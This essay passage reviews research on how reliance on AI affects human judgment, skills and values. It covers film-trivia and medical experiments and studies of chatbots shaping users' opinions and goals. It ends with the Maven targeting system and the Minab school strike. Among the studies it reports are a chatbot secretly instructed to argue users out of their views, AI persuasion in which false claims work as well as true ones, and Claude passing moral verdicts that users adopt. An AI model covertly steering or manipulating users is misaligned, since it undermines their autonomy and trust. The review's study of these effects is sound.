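Part of judgment is deciding whether the evidence is good enough to act on. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model would probably get wrong, and the model they used almost always did.

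In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the groups with no money at stake, people with AI gave the right answer 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some of them to wrong answers on questions they would otherwise have got right. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

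Some participants won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They asked for less advice and made fewer mistakes, but those with AI still declined to answer only 2% to 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% for those without it. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or it appeared automatically on the screen.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. Someone whose chatbot usually gets facts right has a fairly good reason to expect it to be right about the colour of a uniform. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

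The result still matters for institutions, which often do best to wait. A hospital board that already has a plausible explanation for its half-empty ward is less likely than a board without one to ask the ward manager, who knows about the missing nurses.

### Learning to distrust an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that whether people come to notice an AI repeatedly misleading them depends on whether somebody tells them the right answers. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the early conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others.

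When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, so they had apparently learned nothing about which kind of adviser they had. Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment, participants trusted language models more than human advisers (83% against 65%).

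Five conversations are not many, and someone who worked with the same system for a year might notice more. But they would still need feedback, and feedback on strategic decisions comes slowly.

### From puzzles to professional decisions

Closing a ward is quite different from solving a logic puzzle. Shaw and Nave's participants had no special training, no colleagues to consult and very little to lose, and the test deliberately used questions on which intuition fails. A doctor who could lose her licence or harm a patient might well be more careful. Shaw described the experiments to Dolan as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map", and he plans field studies in medicine, law and education.

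In one respect, the puzzles may make people look better than they would at work, because puzzle answers are easier to check. Checking why a ward is half empty takes days, while anyone can check in a few seconds that a 10-cent ball gives the wrong total. Many participants still accepted wrong answers like that one.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that neither a medical degree nor a course on AI makes people immune to AI's mistakes. In one experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another, doctors trained in how AI works and fails were still misled by a language model's mistakes. Sánchez considers this evidence tentative because it comes from single studies or from designs with clear limits.

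The strongest trial in the review, of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme, had more favourable results. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and had 44% less reading to do. Because an average can hide grave errors, the researchers also counted cancers that came to light between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the extra detections did not come with more missed cancers. People can therefore keep the final say, rely heavily on AI and get better results. But it took over 100,000 women to show this, and decisions such as closing a hospital ward are too rare for a similar test.

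Professionals can also defer too little. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access apparently still judged for themselves, and they did much worse than if they had copied its answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, so ignoring a current one could hurt diagnoses even more.

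### Do people lose the skill?

Overruling an AI takes skill as well as willingness. The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use the procedure to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen helps them find more. But Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after hospitals introduced such AI, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

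In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. After the researchers adjusted for differences in patients and doctors, the change from the first period to the last was not significant. The experienced doctors' results changed little throughout. However, three of the less experienced doctors each did fewer than 30 procedures in the final period, so the study could have missed a moderate loss or gain.

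Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better later, but they studied only six doctors. Together, these results don't establish that experienced professionals lose their skills after a few months or years with AI. Spotting polyps is also a narrow visual skill, and strategic judgment might fade faster or slower.

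The evidence is stronger for skills that people never acquire. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to the graph problems. It fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds.

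Students did not become faster on a separate placement test when they were supervised, which suggests that their speed elsewhere did not come from being better at mathematics. On randomly assigned questions in those supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem also fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of answers had been correct before, that would mean about 53% afterwards. In unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85%.

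Rismanchian and colleagues didn't observe students using AI, and the 25% fall is uncertain, since the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 2% to 44%. An earlier experiment they cite supports their explanation. Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 students either GPT-4 or no AI while they practised mathematics. Students with unrestricted access did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam, which they sat without AI. This is close to the concern Bainbridge reported, since students who let AI do their exercises may never learn enough to tell when it is wrong.

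### Teams of people and AI

People don't seem to know reliably when to follow AI and when to overrule it. If they did, a person working with AI would do better than either alone, which on average hasn't happened. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from that analysis in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69% and the AI alone 73%.

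Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. An October update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers. Still, the two analyses reached much the same result from almost entirely different studies.

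An institution that cares only about average accuracy could take this as a reason to remove the person wherever AI does better alone, and competition would add to the pressure. The usual reply is that the person is there to catch rare disasters or to take responsibility, and an average score measures neither. That reply depends on how well the person can catch the disasters, which few of these experiments tested.

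### When people overrule AI well

Some people do use AI without simply accepting its answers. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), Riedl and Weidmann analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, got only 39% right by itself, yet talking to it raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve, so they can't simply have copied its answers.

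Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't reply. Those people did worse than people working alone on every question that the AI got wrong. In a conversation, someone can ask how the AI reached its answer, notice a contradiction or use part of a bad answer. But conversation alone doesn't protect people, since the participants in Jones and colleagues' study also talked with the model and often believed it. The results may differ because those models were told to defend a wrong answer, whereas Llama was just bad at the questions.

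Having more time also helps people judge AI answers for themselves. When the chatbot was wrong in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a deadline rejected its answer and found the right one about 6% of the time, compared with roughly 18% for people without one. Some of this gap arose because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The experts who found the flaws in the AI-written papers for Kirgis and colleagues had plenty of time, and they had already worked on the same questions themselves.

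It also helps if people reach a view before they see the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from doctors and AI systems was more accurate than using either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. If the doctors had seen the AI's diagnosis first and adopted it, they would have repeated its mistakes, and combining the answers would have improved accuracy very little.

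Finally, some people are better than others at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann found that this ability overlaps with being good at the task alone but is partly separate from it. People who were good at working out what the AI knows tended to do better with it, but did no better alone. A hospital's best diagnostician may therefore not be the best person to check the software's diagnoses.

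## Can reliance on AI change what people want, and not only what they believe?

The displacement argument's boldest conclusion, that people would lose the ability to reset society's goals, requires AI to change what people want as well as what they believe. Researchers can tell when an AI has misled someone about a logic puzzle or a diagnosis because those have right answers, but most goals don't. If a hospital board asks its software what the hospital should care about and likes the reply, nobody can mark the reply wrong.

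Some changes of goal matter much more than others. Suppose a nurse wants to help sick people and plans to do it by running a ward. If a chatbot convinces her that she would do more good by teaching, she has changed a sub-goal. She still wants to help sick people, but has a new belief about how to do it. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that research posts never go to nurses over forty, it has changed which aims seem feasible, and she may give up on research without ever deciding against it. If after a year of conversations she cares more about status than about sick people, she has changed a final aim, something she wants for its own sake.

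People should change their sub-goals when they learn something. A change in their final aims is more serious because they use those aims to judge everything else, including the advice they get. The nurse can revise her plans, as Chin and colleagues require of anyone in control, but if her final aims have shifted, she will revise her plans to pursue something she didn't want before.

### What makes a goal someone's own?

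Everybody gets goals from other people, and the nurse may have picked hers up from her mother. So a goal can be a person's own even if it came from someone else. Philosophers who write about autonomy, or self-government, have looked for a better test of whether a goal is a person's own.

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a person's freedom depends on whether she endorses the desires she acts on. Besides ordinary desires, such as wanting a cigarette, people have desires about their desires, such as wishing the craving would not move them. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one you act on. In Frankfurt's view, an addict who takes a drug while wishing he would act on a different desire is not free, because he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on.

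Suppose a chatbot suggests that the nurse go into management. She takes up the idea, and two years later she is glad that this ambition drives her. By Frankfurt's test the ambition is hers, even though a machine suggested it. But in a passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, he wrote that a person also lacks free will if the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". If the chatbot alone produced that match in the nurse, she may lack free will too.

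The endorsement can also come from the same source as the goal. If the nurse has talked to the chatbot every evening for those two years, it may have influenced her view of which ambitions are worth having. We could ask whether she endorses her endorsement, but the same question would apply to each further endorsement, without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt responded by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning she feels no restlessness or resistance. This ends the regress, but it also makes the test easier to pass for someone an AI has steered gently, since gentle steering causes little restlessness.

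The philosopher John Christman looks at how a person came to have a desire. In his survey *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, he asks whether people act freely if their desires lack "the pedigree of authenticity". His own test is roughly whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her the desire if she had paid attention to it while thinking clearly and not deceiving herself. An example in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* shows why this history might matter. A woman was raised to believe that women ought to be subordinate to men, and when she reflects on her life she approves of it. She seems to pass Frankfurt's test, but Christman can ask whether her upbringing left her able to question what it taught her.

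Whether Christman would consider the ambition the nurse's own therefore depends on what happened in the conversations. If the chatbot asked what she enjoyed and told her honestly what managers do all day, she would probably have no objection to the process. If its supplier had instructed it to steer nurses towards expensive management courses, she would probably object once she found out, and the ambition would then not be hers, even if she had felt as satisfied with it as in the first case.

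This test works well for manipulation but less well for drift. The conversations helped shape the nurse who now looks back on them, so if they made her care about status, she may well be grateful for them. There may also be no single step to object to. When the hospital in the earlier example went from trying to shorten its waiting times to pursuing telephone appointments, every step was reasonable and nobody deceived anyone.

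Endorsing a desire can mean several things. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, mentions wanting to have it, taking it as a reason to act, and not being alienated from it. The nurse could meet one of these conditions but not another. For example, she could think management is a sensible goal but still feel that she is following somebody else's plan.

On either account, a goal that an AI suggested can become a person's own. Authorship, which depends on a person's own reasons, is closer to Christman's account, because both concern how the goal came about. But later endorsement still matters. If the nurse reconsiders management after two years, compares it with teaching and research, and would leave if she found it didn't help patients, then her own reasons now explain why she keeps the goal, even though they had little to do with why she adopted it.

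### Asking a chatbot what is right

The best evidence on how often people hand value judgments to AI comes from records of real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from the Claude.ai website and app during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

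They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her real values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure him into putting economic needs above the environment when he doesn't really rank them that way. Or he might have it draft a public comment because he is short of time, and the comment might misstate his position.

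A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues measured the *potential* for disempowerment instead. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. A conversation had mild potential to distort value judgments if the person occasionally asked for Claude's opinion on values but kept her own authority. It was moderate if she regularly had Claude rule on right and wrong, for example on whether she was a good person, and severe if she handed over her moral judgment systematically. Anthropic's summary of the research gives these approximate rates:

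| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that involve values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each severe form therefore occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Counting all three levels, people delegated value judgments in about 2% of conversations, and nearly three-quarters of those cases were mild.

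These averages are low partly because so many people use Claude to write software, where fewer than 1% of conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for health and for society and culture. People typically invited Claude's judgments by asking questions such as "am I wrong". Claude sometimes called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do, and users rarely argued. Others asked for complete messages to a partner or relative and appeared to send them unchanged.

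Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. Children defer to their parents, and patients reasonably treat doctors as authorities. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is just as able to see the world accurately and live by her values. Losing a skill is disempowering only if she needs it to understand her situation, to sense what matters to her or to act on what matters. This distinction is sensible, and it means that evidence of people deferring to AI, including the experiments on cognitive surrender, doesn't by itself show that AI has changed what anyone wants.

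Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. People seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me", which is close to the alienation that Killmister mentions.

They found no actual distortion of value judgments in this sample, but their method could detect one only if the person recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would usually express no regret, because nothing would seem wrong by her new values. Records like these can therefore show that people ask AI what matters, but they are poor evidence of whether the answers change people's final aims.

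### Ratings and the rise over time

The same team examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that people had acted or made judgments against their own values, but people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still approved.

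This could matter because companies train chatbots partly on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers to guide training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make such replies much more or less common.

Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. The cause is unknown. People may have become more comfortable discussing personal troubles with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have given users fewer technical failures to complain about, which would have raised the share of personal conversations in the sample. A shift towards riskier topics can't be the whole explanation, because the rate rose within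 those topics too. People choose whether to rate conversations, so those who do may differ from other Claude users.

Another limit is that Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so they could miss gradual changes in a person's goals. If someone asks a chatbot for a moral ruling every week for a year, each of the 52 conversations might look mild even if together they changed her.

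### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments can measure changes of opinion more directly, because the researchers decide what the AI argues for. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and those they gave in a later survey.

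Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on that experiment, later ran two more with his team, involving 2,582 people in total and topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. When someone typed "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with an argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026), people who saw such suggestions moved almost half a point on a five-point scale towards the position the suggestions favoured, even if they accepted none of them. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

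The team's abstract, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, adds that the assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text. Part of the effect thus seems to come from getting people to put an argument into their own writing. This would also make the influence harder for them to notice, because they made the case themselves. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't help.

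Warnings can make AI less persuasive in open conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to change their minds. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. Perhaps people argue back when they think they are facing an opponent, and don't see an autocomplete suggestion that way.

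Writing assistants can also affect which ideas people consider. *Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of writing with an opinionated assistant, reports that suggestions made while people were working out what to say influenced which ideas felt natural to pursue next. The evidence isn't strictly causal. But if the effect is real, a hospital manager who drafts next year's priorities with an AI assistant could end up with a different list without changing her mind about anything, because the suggestions affected which aims she thought of.

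### Open persuasion and hidden persuasion

AI is now better than skilled people at changing minds in a text conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on ten British policy issues. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

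The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. This suggests that the AI changed people's support for the policies mostly by changing what they believed about them.

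When the researchers contacted the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to one. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. Other users got an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

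The researchers estimated how each group would have voted on a payment of $1,500 a month. The single open conversation moved the estimated vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved it by 1 point, and the true effect could easily have been zero.

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations in the hidden-argument group, and 40% of those users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Rarity doesn't explain everything, though, because users whose earlier habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as users with the fewest openings, and their views moved no further. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation.

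A smaller test within the same experiment suggests that whether people are paying attention to the subject matters more than whether the persuasion is hidden. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed it to present social media favourably to some people and even-handedly to others. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the hidden argument about basic income and 0.36 for the open conversation. Three weeks later, 0.101 standard deviations of the shift remained. The co-writing results fit this pattern. Naaman's participants, who were also concentrating on the subject throughout, moved nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as far as people did in the open conversation.

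Users who got the hidden argument were also more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade its users both effectively and secretly by changing a chatbot's instructions. They also list reasons why a determined company might do better. For instance, they deliberately kept their instructions restrained and didn't train the model to be persuasive.

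### Could goals drift without anyone noticing?

The results from Velez and colleagues are good evidence against the idea that a chatbot gradually converts its users by slipping an opinion into unrelated conversations. The displacement argument is about people who ask the AI what their situation means and what they should do about it. The subject comes up all the time because it is their own work or life, and it has their attention. A hospital board that every month discusses its software's explanation of waiting times is more like the participants whom Velez and colleagues paid to discuss social media than like the users who saw basic income mentioned in passing.

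Whether small effects accumulate depends on how quickly they fade compared with how often they recur. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 15% of the AI's effect was left after roughly ten months. Suppose the effect fades at a steady rate, and someone has one conversation every ten months that moves her 13 points. In the long run, she would be about 2 points from her original position just before each new conversation. If she instead got a 1-point push every month, she would be nearly 5 points away before each push. Real shifts in opinion probably don't fade so steadily, and people may get used to an argument they have heard before. Still, constant mild influence could have a more lasting effect than a single strong push.

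There is little direct evidence that the effect accumulates. Velez and colleagues surveyed their users every week and saw no clear growth, but those users encountered the topic only two or three times on average. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer after each judgment. They became more biased themselves. This shows that repeated contact can change a person's judgment, but the experiment did not test whether it can change their goals.

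The persuasion experiments aren't much evidence about final aims either. Someone who comes to support a basic income may still want what she wanted before, such as fewer people in poverty, and have a new belief about how to achieve it. The death penalty is closer to a question of values, but even there an argument about the Constitution could change someone's view of the policy without changing her sense of justice. So we have fairly strong evidence that AI can change people's sub-goals when they engage with it directly, some evidence that it affects which aims come to mind, and hardly any that it changes what they want for its own sake.

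People often stop wanting what they think they can't have. Suppose a hospital's software reports every year that keeping a maternity ward in a small town is unaffordable. At first the board regrets this. After ten years its members, some of whom joined after the ward closed, may no longer think that local births are part of caring for the district. This is a sensible adaptation if the software was right. But if its analysis left out a cheap way to share midwives with the next town, they have lost something they once valued because of a mistake about costs, and they would probably endorse their new priorities if asked.

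Changes like this could also spread without individual persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI producing much of the culture from which people get their values. Sharma and colleagues suggest how competition could introduce altered values sooner. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with AI working alone. If such teams are cheaper and faster, their work could replace other people's even when it no longer expresses what the people in the team care about.

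To find out whether final aims drift, researchers would have to ask people what they value before they start relying on AI, ask them again years later, and compare their answers with those of people who rely on it much less. They would also need to ask about more than satisfaction, since people whose aims had drifted might still be satisfied.

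## What has happened in war, where AI already turns intelligence into proposed targets?

The US military uses AI to turn intelligence into proposed targets, and a person approves each strike. War is a useful test of human judgment because the people approving strikes, unlike the volunteers who solved puzzles for Shaw and Nave, are trained professionals who know that a mistake can kill civilians. It is also hard to study because armies keep most of the relevant records secret. The best publicly documented system is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting.

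### From sensor feeds to a strike order

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch, so in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have AI review the footage first. Google worked on the project until 2018 and left after its employees protested. Palantir, a data company, became the main contractor and built the platform that commanders now use.

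*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how the platform works from sensor to strike. Maven first combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts review the labels. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the forces that could strike it, using measures such as time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result on surveillance video.

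In the Iran war, Maven also proposed attack routes and munitions, according to a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises. The work divides roughly like this:

| Step in the loop | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Merges the feeds and detects objects | Collect and update the intelligence that the software uses |
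| Interpretation | Labels objects, finds patterns and answers questions | Check the labels and decide what counts as a target |
| Choice | Ranks the available forces and proposes courses of action | Choose among them and approve the strike |
| Action | Passes on the order and displays the result | Carry out the strike and assess the damage |

The language model came later, after Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Users have since been able to question the system in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. These tasks are much closer to what Boyd meant by orientation than detecting lorries is.

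Reports differ on how much Claude did in Iran. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Both could be describing the same process if Claude picks out a location and an analyst then turns it into a target. Claude may not stay in Maven for long, because the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work in response to Anthropic's refusal to drop contract terms that barred its use for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

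Using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

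Whether software gives analysts more time to think about each target depends on how commanders use the time it saves. Suppose an analyst used to spend 97 minutes collecting data on a target and three minutes thinking about it. If software does all the collecting, she can spend the full 100 minutes thinking about one target, or she can get through 33 targets and still think about each for only three minutes. An army at war has strong reasons to prefer getting through more targets.

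### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before they had Maven. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, so the pace fell to about 400 a day after the first day. Hudson, in a critical commentary, gives a total of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, almost all with Maven's support.

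Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said that US forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets. He insisted that humans made the final decision to strike, according to Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, but the time available to review each target also depends on how many teams were working at once. Five review teams working around the clock could have spent about seven minutes on each target, and fifty teams could have spent 72 minutes. The Pentagon hasn't published how many people did this work.

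People may also have done much of the reviewing before the war began. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, US officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Preparing targets early allows more careful work, but it also risks striking a place that has changed since the review. Cooper's statement that humans have the final say doesn't show how good the reviews were, because it would be true whether someone studied a target for an hour or glanced at it for a minute.

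### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to Frankel (2026) in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*. Iranian authorities have given death tolls from 155 to more than 175, according to Hudson. UN investigators put the toll at 156 or more, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

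The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

US officials have said little about the strike in public. President Trump tried to blame Iran for it, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. On 11 March officials told The New York Times that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault, and that investigators had examined whether AI or other software was to blame. By 20 September the government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

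The fullest account of the causes comes from Bloomberg, which reported that month on an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, says those officials blamed old intelligence, out-of-date satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Of these causes, its headline mentions only AI. The staff cuts had hit the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians especially hard.

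*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives more detail about the strike on an Iranian primary school. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the site. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command had also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

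In July, three people had given CNN a somewhat different account. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If both accounts are right, one program showed people warnings about old intelligence while some of their colleagues relied on another program to flag it. But both accounts depend on unnamed sources describing an inquiry that outsiders can't read.

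According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the UN's independent fact-finding mission examined the attack and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. It also described the school as clearly identifiable. The mission's finding requires less proof than a criminal conviction.

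The mission also concluded that the attackers had aimed a missile at the school, YAC News reported, so the missile didn't hit the school by accident after missing the base. Satellites had photographed the building, and an analyst had understood the photographs. The failure came between the analysis and the strike, because the people who chose the target were apparently using an interpretation of the site that was about ten years out of date.

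### Was the failure human?

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame* argues that people were at fault. Reviewers who had only old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argues that the real problem was the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI.

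An earlier mistake, made without a language model, gives this reading some support. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that might have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

Others think AI changed the conditions in which people reviewed targets. Someone who expects software to catch outdated intelligence has less reason to check for it herself. Bainbridge saw a similar problem in chemical plants.

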